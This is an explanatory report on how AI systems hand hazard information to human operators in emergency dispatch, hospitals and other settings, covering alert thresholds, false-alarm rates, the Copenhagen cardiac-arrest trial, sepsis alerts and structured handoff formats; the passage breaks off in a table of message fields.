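# Handing hazard information from AI systems to human operators

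## What a hazard handoff is and where AI systems already make one

A hazard is a condition that can cause harm if nobody acts on it, such as a gas leak, a drug allergy, a stolen password or a fishing boat in a ship's path. An incident is an unwanted event that has happened or is under way. A handoff passes information about a hazard or incident from one party to another, often along with responsibility for it. Nurses make handoffs at the end of a shift, and emergency call-takers make them when they send a job to a dispatcher. AI systems now do part of this work by turning recordings, sensor readings or long files into a short message for an operator, who reads it and has to decide what to do. The operator may be a dispatcher, a nurse, a security analyst or a captain steering a ship from an office on shore.

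### A call in progress

Sumter County, Florida, handles about 80,000 911 calls a year. An AI system from Motorola transcribes and summarises all of them, according to the county's 911 coordinator, Stephen Kennedy, in the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. Call-takers in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, use a similar product from Prepared. The county's chief of emergency communications, Anthony Mignogna, described its screen to Police1, a trade site for police. The article promotes the product, so it is useful only for how the screen works, not as evidence that it helps. An address appears on a map as the call comes in. A transcript runs while the caller talks, and within seconds a summary appears beside it and keeps updating. If the caller answers yes to the question about weapons, the software highlights that answer separately.

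Suppose a man calls emergency services because his wife has collapsed. The event is the collapse. The records are the audio, the transcript and the phone's location, which is telemetry (data that sensors or software log automatically). The system is the software that transcribes the call and summarizes the transcript, typically with a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text). The message is the summary on the screen. The operator is the call-taker, who reads the summary while the husband is still talking, and the action is sending an ambulance.

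The message always trails the event. The vendor Knogin's developer page, *PSAP Call Summary Service*, describes a design for public safety answering points (PSAPs), the offices that pick up 911 calls. The software checks the call transcript every 15 seconds and writes a new summary if at least 100 characters have accumulated since the last one. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a caller says nearly 40 words between checks. If the caller's only words since the last summary are "He's stopped breathing", which is 22 characters, and the line then goes quiet, the old summary stays on the screen. The call-taker will presumably have heard the words, but a dispatcher who has only the summary will not know about them.

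NCC News (2026) reported that Onondaga County, New York, has begun to generate call summaries that should give responders a clearer picture before they arrive. A relay is any step at which a person or system receives information, restates it and passes it on. A paramedic who reads one of these summaries is at least two relays from the caller. Emergency services have long-standing practices for making relays more reliable. In a read-back, the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can correct it. Escalation means passing a warning to another person or a higher authority when the first recipient does not or cannot act, as when every ambulance in the district is busy.

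### Alerts, summaries and takeover requests

An alert is a short signal that a hazard may be present. In Sumter County the system can flag words such as "cardiac arrest" or "shooting", and Kennedy said this lets dispatchers send help while the call-taker is still collecting details. The operator only has to decide whether to believe the signal enough to act or look further. Reading an alert takes a second or two, but the time the operator then has to deal with it depends on the hazard. There is almost no time for a cardiac arrest, and perhaps an hour for a strange login on an office computer.

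A summary condenses records for someone who has not read them. It makes more work for the operator, who has to build a picture of the whole case from it and then choose among several possible actions. An operator on a live call has seconds to do this, a nurse taking over a ward may have a few minutes per patient, and a security manager reading about last night's intrusion may have the morning. Operators can check the summary against the records only if they have time, and otherwise have to rely on the summary alone.

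A takeover request is a signal from an automated system that a person must take control within a set time. A self-steering car might issue one when it reaches roadworks it cannot handle, as might a ship's navigation software when it meets traffic outside its limits. The person must stop what they were doing, work out what is happening and start steering, within seconds on the road and somewhat longer at sea. Ignoring an alert leaves things as they were, but if the person ignores a takeover request, the system will soon stop steering, and nobody will be in control unless it has a safe fallback.

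Real products mix these forms. In Delaware County, the highlighted mention of a weapon is an alert inside a summary. A good takeover request would also need a few words of summary, because the driver has to know what to steer around.

### Having the facts and knowing what they mean

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the standard account of situation awareness in 1995. It has three levels that build on one another. At Level 1, perception, the operator notices the relevant facts. At Level 2, comprehension, she understands what they mean together for her task. At Level 3, projection, she can tell what is likely to happen next.

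In an invented example, a woman calls emergency services the morning after a storm. She has a headache and feels sick. Her husband is drowsy and hard to rouse, and the dog has vomited. The power has been out since midnight, and they have a generator running in the garage. Those are the Level 1 facts. The Level 2 understanding is that generator exhaust is filling the house with carbon monoxide. At Level 3, the call-taker realizes that the husband may stop breathing before the ambulance arrives and that a paramedic who walks in unprepared could be poisoned too. Before asking anything else, she tells the woman to get everyone outside.

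A summary could accurately list everything the caller reported, including the headache, the nausea, the drowsy husband, the sick dog, the power cut and the generator, and a call-taker with two seconds to spare could still easily read it as food poisoning. The danger lies in the combination of the generator and the four symptoms, but a flat list gives the generator the same weight as the dog. A keyword flag would probably not help either, because none of these words belongs on a list with "shooting".

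APCO International, an association of emergency-communications staff, raises a similar complaint in promoting a webinar, *Supporting Call Takers in the Moment*, whose premise is that live transcripts often fail to give call-takers what they need during a call. The webinar blurb is thin evidence and contains no data, but its premise fits Endsley's scheme. A transcript supplies material for Level 1 and leaves the higher levels to a call-taker who is also trying to calm the caller.

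The obvious fix, which may well be the right one, is to have the system put "possible carbon monoxide poisoning" at the top. But the system would then be interpreting the facts, and an interpretation can be wrong in a way that a list of facts cannot. An operator who would have thought through the bare list may also stop doing so once the system supplies an answer. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Shinjeng Lin, whom NCC News interviewed as an expert on AI in high-pressure settings, warned that people may come to rely on the Onondaga system too much.

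### How a message can be wrong

If the generator is missing from that summary, that is an omission, meaning a fact the operator needed that is in the source records but not in the message. If the summary puts the generator in the garden, that is misinformation, meaning a statement that is false or that no source supports. The term applies whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

A summary can match its transcript and still contain misinformation. The Police1 article gives the example of a caller whose muffled "alley" might be heard as "valley". If the speech software writes "valley", the summariser copies the error and the ambulance goes to the wrong place. Lin expected such errors because people in an emergency do not speak in their normal tone. The remedy has to start with provenance, the record of which source supports a statement. The call-taker can check the address by listening again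 if it links to the moment in the audio where the caller gave it, rather than only to the transcript, which contains the same error.

Alerts are simpler to score because an alert either fires or does not. The table shows a hypothetical system that screens 1,000 emergency calls, 50 of which involve the kind of hazard it looks for.

| | Real hazard | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
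| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the system detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real hazards, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. More than two-thirds of the alerts are therefore false, despite the system's fairly high sensitivity and specificity.

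There is no trick in this. Harmless calls outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them still produces a lot of false alarms. If p is the share of all cases that are real hazards, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If the number of real hazards drops from 50 to 10 and the software stays the same, the positive predictive value falls to about 7%, with 8 real alerts among 107. To work out how often the alarm will be right, a buyer therefore needs to know how common the hazard is in the calls the centre receives, as well as the software's sensitivity and specificity.

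The bottom row of the table shows that 10 of the 865 calls that raised no alert are real hazards, roughly one in 87. An operator who has seen 86 calls without an alert turn out fine has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### Where AI systems already do this

The change is easiest to see in emergency calls. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on a poll of 740 emergency-communications professionals that put the share of American 911 centres "using, piloting or evaluating" AI at 42%. That figure includes centres that are only testing or considering AI, so the share using it daily must be lower. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine jobs such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Some centres already let AI handle non-emergency calls on its own, according to WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). Researchers in Copenhagen have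 run a randomised trial of software that alerts dispatchers to a likely cardiac arrest.

In hospitals, language models draft the notes that go with a patient from one team to the next, for a clinician to correct and sign. Security teams receive far more telemetry than anyone can read, so they use AI tools to pick out suspicious events and write up incidents for managers, a use that Google has studied on its own staff. In shipping, software combines camera and radar data to spot obstacles and warns the officer on the bridge or a remote captain. Emergency managers, who plan for disasters and coordinate the response, mostly use general-purpose language models for research, note-taking, translation and compiling information.

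### What emergency managers want, and what they distrust

The fullest recent record of these officials' opinions, and a fairly candid one, is *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a report for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations. The first round, on current problems, drew on officials from just 14 states, counties, cities and towns. The project also belongs to a coalition that exists to promote AI in the field, so people with no interest in the technology were unlikely to take part.

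Situation awareness was the challenge officials named most often, in both large and small jurisdictions. They described watching several platforms at once and combining the results by hand. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," a county official said. A rural manager described filtering "a lot of white noise" to find what mattered and then relaying it to local partners who needed to know. Vendors now propose to have software do the filtering and relaying that this manager does by hand. Participants feared that amid the noise they would misjudge a key sign and fail to act or do the wrong thing.

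Participants therefore wanted AI mainly for situation awareness. Of the 40 uses they identified, they most often named those in this category as the most valuable, about twice as often as planning. They saw the most promise in forecasts of a disaster's direct and knock-on effects, and many also wanted help turning masses of data into information relevant to a decision. These requests correspond to Endsley's Levels 2 and 3, where AI output is hardest to check. An official can compare a reported road closure with the highway department's log, but has no such record to check a forecast of what a flood will do tonight.

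Participants doubted the accuracy of current models and worried about losing the human judgement and relationships their work depends on. Some staff already use language models through personal accounts. Managers whose organisations had not approved a model feared that staff, especially less experienced ones, would miss errors in the output and base recommendations on them. Greenberg and Anderson therefore list human validation before any action as a safeguard, and one jurisdiction already has an experienced planner check its model's output.

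*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report for the US Department of Homeland Security, contains very similar advice. Participants in the laboratory's tabletop exercises suggested treating AI as an intern rather than an assistant, with a person reviewing all its work before making a decision. Practitioners wanted AI to support human decisions, not replace them. Barr and colleagues warn that people leave a tool unused when they have too little confidence in it and make harmful decisions based on its output when they have too much. They also cite research in which a language model's early errors sharply reduced users' trust and made it hard to rebuild.

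In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos describes May 2025 panels in which police and residents voiced related worries about system failures and the misinterpretation of critical information in AI-assisted dispatch. Many still thought careful adoption would be worth the risk.

Barr and colleagues also point out that data may be incomplete, a problem that reviewing messages cannot solve. Practitioners worry about data quality, especially during the response, when damaged sensors leave gaps. Much of what an emergency office knows is on paper, on sticky notes or in conversations between colleagues, where a language model cannot reach it. Strictly speaking, a summary does not omit a fact that was never in the records, so a reviewer could find that it matches every record in the system perfectly and still not learn that a bridge is out.

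More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to figures that Greenberg and Anderson cite. Treating an AI system like an intern is sensible in an office where a supervisor has time to review its work. In a one-person office, the person who needs the summary because she has no time to read the records is also supposed to check it against them.

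## Deciding when to alert the operator

A person running an emergency office alone has no time to investigate everything that software could flag, so someone has to decide in advance how many alerts it will send. Most detectors give each case a score, often an estimate of the probability that the hazard is present, and alert the operator when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real hazards but also flags more harmless cases that resemble them. Reducing both missed hazards and false alarms requires a better detector.

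Dispatchers faced this trade-off before they had software to help. To identify a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping, they usually ask whether the patient is conscious and then whether he is breathing normally. But many patients gasp after the heart stops, and callers report the gasps as breathing. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) describes a theoretical study of what would happen if dispatchers skipped the question about breathing. With both questions, they would recognise 90% of arrests. With only the first, they would recognise all of them, but three times as many people without a cardiac arrest would get the full emergency response.

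The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs C and a missed hazard costs M, in whatever unit the service can agree on. If the hazard has probability p, acting on it is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × C, which works out as

p > C / (C + M).

A dispatch centre that considers a missed cardiac arrest 50 times as bad as a wasted ambulance trip should act whenever the probability of an arrest exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This threshold is right even though many of the alerts would be false. The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the cases scored at 2% turn out to be arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that built models from past data, and none had checked calibration.

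### Why most alerts for a rare hazard are false

Researchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran software to detect cardiac arrests on live calls and compared the results with the national cardiac arrest registry. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported that the software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019, of which 1,110, or about one in 152, concerned a cardiac arrest. The software had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%.

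The software caught 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, or about 943. It also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the 167,939 calls that involved no arrest, or about 4,370. Roughly 943 of 5,310 alerts were therefore correct, a positive predictive value of just under 18%. The paper's raw counts are slightly different, probably because of rounding and exclusions. It reports 5,847 alerts, of which 5,242 entered the trial, and 4,283 of those were false.

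The dispatchers' own judgement on the same body of calls makes a useful comparison. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests recognised, of 1,110 | about 943 | about 860 |
| Arrests missed | about 167 | about 250 |
| False alarms | about 4,370 | about 670 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software found about 80 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised about 3,700 more false alarms. For half of its alerts to be correct, its developers would have to reduce the share of calls without a cardiac arrest that it flags from 2.6% to about 0.6%, without making it miss more arrests.

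### The Copenhagen trial

A randomised trial used the same calls. The software turned speech into text and, every second, recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability crossed the threshold, a random-number program assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, an alert reading "Suspect cardiac arrest" appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, according to the trial's registry entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, by Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark. In the control group, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not display it. Dispatchers who saw no alert therefore could not tell whether the software had suppressed one.

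The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training for the job. They were free to ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

Blomberg and colleagues then matched the calls to the registry and excluded those that could not test recognition, such as calls in which someone had started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 with a visible alert (93.1%) and 304 of the 336 with a suppressed one (90.5%). The difference could well be chance (P = .15), though a trial of this size might miss a small benefit. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 64.8% of the calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of those without one.

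Dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. Those in the control group, for whom the alert was hidden, recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Showing the alert therefore made almost no difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised the arrest from that point.

If the dispatchers had acted on every alert they were shown, they would have recognised the remaining 22 cardiac arrests in that group, and the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner. The 32 missed arrests in the control group bring the number of extra arrests recognised to 54. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert in both groups would also have sent 1,519 full cardiac-arrest responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, increasing ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about 28 extra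 responses for each extra arrest recognised.

### Were the dispatchers wrong to ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and wrote that the dispatchers should have been given more education. Training may help. In another Danish study that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed, recognition rose from 82% to 93% after dispatchers learned to use their existing protocol on every call, with pop-up reminders. Byrsell (2024) compared two decision support systems in Sweden in *Race against time*. Dispatchers trained in the newer system recognised 92% of recognisable arrests, compared with 85% under the old one, but the median time to send an ambulance grew by 22 seconds. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

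Another possible explanation is that the dispatchers had good reason to ignore the alerts. More than four in five were false, so a dispatcher was usually right to carry on with her questions. Even that figure makes the alerts look more useful than they were, because the correct ones include arrests that she would have recognised anyway. The alerts that would have changed her response, if followed, comprised 54 for missed arrests and 1,519 false alerts that would have triggered a new full response, so only about one in 29 was for a real arrest. This is approximate, since some of the 54 patients may have received a full response for another reason.

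Dispatchers also had little chance to learn that the software could detect cardiac arrests that they could not. During the trial, the software displayed 2,581 alerts in 16 months, about five a day for the entire centre. Dispatchers saw an alert and still failed to recognise a confirmed arrest in only 22 cases, about one every three weeks across the whole staff. Unless someone told them afterwards, those dispatchers might never have found out that they had been wrong.

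Laboratory work supports this. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that had proved true. Dispatchers who did the same would have responded to fewer than one alert in five.

There is still a decent case that the service would have gained from full compliance. An extra 2.7% of ambulance dispatches is not a huge burden, and nearly two-thirds of the falsely flagged patients were already getting the full response, presumably because they were seriously ill with something else. By the formula above, heeding the alerts is worthwhile if a missed arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary full response. Many services would say it is, but one short of physician cars might not, especially as recognition often comes too late to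 help. Survival after an out-of-hospital arrest in Sweden was 12% in 2022, according to Byrsell, so recognising 54 more arrests would save far fewer than 54 lives.

The alerts may therefore have been worth following for the service as a whole while seeming nearly worthless to each dispatcher. Their low positive predictive value explains the dispatchers' behaviour without assuming carelessness or poor training. The trial cannot confirm this explanation because it varied neither the training nor the alert threshold. Blomberg and colleagues called for both better specificity and better interaction between dispatchers and the software.

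Two features of the design probably made things worse. The protocol gave dispatchers no option between ignoring the alert and sending a physician, although asking the caller to check the patient's breathing again would have taken only seconds. The tool also gave no explanation of how it reached its predictions (*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Dispatchers could not see which of the caller's words had triggered an alert, so they had no quick way to tell a correct alert from a false one.

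### What has followed in dispatch centres

Ambulance Victoria, in Australia, planned a randomised trial of AIDE, a tool that analyses emergency calls and alerts the call-taker to a likely cardiac arrest. In April 2022 the Heart Foundation wrote that the trial would measure AIDE's effect on identification, and that call-takers had historically failed to identify more than 20% of arrests. Safer Care Victoria's project page, *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest*, reported promising early results in August 2021 and gave March 2022 as the expected date for final outcomes. The page now lists the project as completed, but no outcomes have been added. Lee and colleagues searched six research databases in August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency medical dispatch, neither of which was the AIDE trial.

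The two trials are the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish one in which dispatchers faced an easier question. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report the Swedish trial in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. They studied moments when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher still conferred with the nurses before deciding.

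The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs taken later, in 68.3% of cases with the marking and 62.5% without it, counting ties as correct. The result only just reached statistical significance (P = .047), the researchers stopped the trial early for administrative reasons, and Lee and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high. The evidence is modest, but it is the better of the two results. Comparing waiting patients largely avoids the base-rate problem, because someone in the queue always has the greatest need. The marking also appeared when the dispatcher had asked for help and had to choose anyway.

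*Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (Beekman, 2026) describes software from the Danish company Corti that has been listening to the city's medical calls and sending dispatchers live prompts since December 2023. The prompts suggest which callers could go to a nurse line instead of getting an ambulance right away, so a false alert can leave a sick person waiting. In 2022, before the prompts began, a woman whom dispatchers had sent to the nurse line waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance and was later found dead. Prompting a dispatcher to downgrade a call should require far stronger evidence than prompting one to send help.

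Seattle's dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring the prompts, but they don't seem to ignore them all. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, according to the fire department, which corrected an earlier claim of 50%. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the increase the prompts caused. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, who co-wrote the Copenhagen trial paper, had hoped dispatchers would use the line more consistently, but they did not. The department has no figures to share on whether callers fared better or worse. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls.

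### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience with alerts of this kind, especially for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with early antibiotics. Sepsis is far more common among hospital patients than cardiac arrest is among emergency callers, which should mean fewer false alarms, but a poor detector can offset that advantage.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built into its software. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%). Its positive predictive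 value was 12%, lower than the Copenhagen detector's, even though sepsis was about ten times as common as the hazard in the Copenhagen study. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given timely antibiotics by clinicians. The study tested an early version of the model at one institution, so it does not establish how well later versions work.

The results for TREWS, a rival system, are more encouraging but very hard to interpret. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed its use in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the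 rest, after adjustment for how ill they were.

The study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond promptly. A doctor may confirm an alert sooner when the case is typical and the treatment obvious, or when the ward has enough staff to look after everyone well. Patients with unclear symptoms may wait longer for confirmation and also die more often. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences such as vital signs, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. The study also did not compare hospitals that had the alert with hospitals that didn't. One of the study's senior researchers, Suchi Saria, founded the company that sells the system.

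A companion paper on TREWS is more informative about alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving many of them, especially false ones. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Together, these figures suggest that staff will keep checking alerts even when most are wrong, provided that enough are right.

The strongest recent evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a system without machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that switched on alerts in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on. Responding to an alert meant examining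 the patient and perhaps ordering a blood test, a far smaller commitment than sending a physician across Copenhagen. That may be part of why the alerts worked, but the trial did not test this.

### An alert budget for one operator

Chemical plants and refineries have had too many alarms for decades, and their engineers have estimated how many one operator can handle. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard, treats an average of about six alarms an hour as very likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the maximum manageable. It defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and says floods should occupy less than 1% of the time. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, gives similar figures: fewer than one alarm in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, one every two minutes is probably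 too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable.

Six an hour comes to 72 in a 12-hour shift. Those limits cover every alarm that reaches the operator, whichever system sends it, and they assume that responding to alarms is a central part of the job. A nurse or call-taker has other work, so her budget should start from the time she can spare:

alerts per hour = minutes available per hour / minutes needed per alert.

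A nurse who can spare six minutes an hour and needs five minutes to assess each patient can handle 1.2 alerts an hour, or about 14 in a 12-hour shift. At the Epic model's positive predictive value of 12%, fewer than two of those 14 would be real. If the software sends more than 14 alerts a shift, the hospital has to raise the alert threshold, find a quicker way to check each alert, or give the work to someone else.

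The Copenhagen case shows that meeting a rate limit is not enough if the alerts rarely give operators information they need. Five visible alerts a day across a whole dispatch centre would easily meet either industrial standard, yet dispatchers behaved much as if the alerts were not there.

Each detector that vendors add also uses up part of the alert budget. Safer Care Victoria listed strokes, heart attacks and domestic violence as possible extensions of AIDE. Suppose a centre ran ten detectors, each wrongly flagging 2.6% of harmless calls, and their errors were independent. The chance of at least one false alert on a harmless call would be 1 − 0.974^10, or about 23%. A call-taker handling ten such calls an hour would see false alerts on two or three of them. That is still within the industrial limits, but the alerts would compete with those callers for her attention.

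### Levels, interruptions and repeats

With a single threshold, a case that barely crosses it produces the same alert as one that is almost certain. Graded levels can attach a different action to each. In a centre like Copenhagen's, a moderate score might prompt the dispatcher to ask about breathing again, while a very high score would trigger an instruction to send the full response. The moderate alerts could then be wrong most of the time without sending ambulances unnecessarily. Levels don't help operators prioritise if every alert is marked urgent, and ISA-18.2 suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and only 5% high. Operators may learn to ignore the lowest level, so a centre should check whether those alerts ever change what they do.

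How to display an alert is a separate choice. An interrupting alert covers the work or demands a response, while a passive one stays on the screen until the operator looks. The Copenhagen alert fell between the two, conspicuous but designed not to interfere with the dispatcher's other work, and the Swedish marking appeared only on request. Neither trial compared displays, so the case for either type rests on reasoning. Interruption makes sense when the hazard will do harm within minutes, the alert is usually right and the operator can act on it immediately. Making a call-taker dismiss a box that is wrong four times in five would distract her from the caller and probably teach her to dismiss it unread. For a slower hazard, such as a patient's gradually rising risk of sepsis, a marked name on a list is usually enough, as long as someone is assigned to read the list.

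Timing can also make each alert more informative. The Copenhagen software could have withheld its alert whenever the dispatcher had already recorded a suspected cardiac arrest. It could also have waited half a minute for her to reach her own conclusion, which would have avoided many redundant alerts. But waiting would have lost the 20-second head start, and survival falls by roughly 10% for each minute without treatment. A designer has to decide whether the alert is mainly meant to speed operators up or to catch what they miss.

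Repeated alerts for one hazard should normally appear as one. A score that hovers around the threshold can cross it many times and trigger a new alert each time. Wong and colleagues calculated that clinicians who reassessed patients every time the Epic score exceeded the threshold would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that an alert starts when the score rises above, say, 60% and does not reset until it falls below 40%. The software should still alert the operator again if the score climbs sharply or a new sign appears, because the operator may not notice that a patient is getting worse if the grouped alert never changes.

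The operator also needs to know when the detector is off. The Copenhagen software missed a quarter of calls during the trial because its servers could not keep up, and the lack of an alert on those calls meant only that the software was not monitoring them.

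## Deciding what the message must contain

The Copenhagen alert said only "Suspect cardiac arrest". A dispatcher with the caller on the line needed little more, because she already knew the address and had heard what had happened. An operator new to the case needs much more, and people in dangerous jobs worked out long ago roughly what that is. Many use fixed formats that list what the sender has to cover, so that a tired or hurried sender doesn't forget something.

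### The formats already in use

Hospital doctors use I-PASS when they hand patients to the next shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. A contingency plan tells the next doctor what to do if the patient gets worse. In the synthesis, the receiver restates the main points, which is a form of read-back.

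SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is shorter and suits phone calls, such as a nurse calling a doctor about a deteriorating patient. The last two items require the nurse to say what she thinks is wrong and what she wants the doctor to do. A junior nurse might otherwise only hint at both.

British emergency services use METHANE for the first report from a major incident. The sender says whether a major incident has been declared, then gives the exact location, type of incident, hazards, access routes, number of casualties, and emergency services present and required. American agencies use the ICS 201, the briefing form of their Incident Command System, when one commander takes over from another. It has space for a sketch map, a summary of the situation and its dangers, the objectives, the actions taken and planned with their times, the chain of command, and a list of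 the resources ordered, showing which have arrived.

*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the international standards body OASIS, defines a data format for public warnings. Both people and software can send these messages. In one of the standard's examples, a network of tsunami sensors on a beach generates warnings without human help. Whenever a message describes an event, the sender must code the event's urgency, severity and certainty separately.

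| Field | Permitted codes |
| --- | --- |
| Urgency | Immediate, Expected (act within the hour), Future, Past, Unknown |
| Severity | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| Certainty | Observed, Likely (above about 50%), Possible (about 50% or less), Unlikely (near zero), Unknown |

A hurricane three days away may be extreme and likely but not yet urgent, while a small gas leak may be immediate, minor and observed. A single scale of red, amber and green would have to rank one above the other without showing why. The protocol makes the recommended action, a contact, and the start and expiry times optional, so a warning can be valid without including any instructions.

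The certainty codes are also coarse. A 40% chance that a dam will fail counts only as "Possible". The designers of the American system for sending warnings to mobile phones had it forward hazard warnings only if the sender had coded certainty as "Observed" or "Likely", with similar cut-offs for urgency and severity. An honest sender therefore could not use it to warn the people below the dam, although a 40% chance of losing a town justifies waking its residents. When software filters warnings by their codes, senders have a reason to exaggerate.

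### What the I-PASS study can show

The best-known evidence that a handoff format helps comes from Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They studied children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, comparing the six months before the wards introduced the I-PASS handoff program with the same calendar months afterwards. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that resulted from an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

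The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether I-PASS was in use, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. It is reassuring that the hospitals started in three staggered waves, which makes a single outside cause less likely, and that the rate of harm not caused by errors barely changed.

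The format's own contribution is much harder to determine. The hospitals introduced it along with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these mattered most.

The study's detailed results also make it hard to conclude simply that the format reduces errors. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital's error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the raw counts give an overall reduction of about 17%. Adding a field also may not prevent the errors it seems designed to prevent. Written handoffs included a medication list more often than before, but medication errors, which made up roughly half of all errors at the start, hardly changed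 (12.0 per 100 admissions before, 11.1 after).

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result among surgical patients: eight of nine content items were still better 18 months after the programme began, but readmissions did not change significantly. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Clarke and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to testing software. It reports that introducing a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

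An AI system that writes under the I-PASS headings reproduces only one part of what the nine hospitals did. It leaves out the training, and it can't supply the final S, which only the receiver can do. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a template alone would achieve. The more modest case for a template is that important facts are less likely to be missing and a missing one is easier to notice.

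### Seven fields for an AI sender

A doctor who gets an SBAR call can ask the nurse questions and may hear worry in her voice. An operator who gets a message from software usually has only the text. The fields below combine the existing formats and add what a human sender would supply if asked.

| Field | Why the operator needs it | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations, with place and time | She can check them, and they go out of date | She takes an hour-old reading for the current one |
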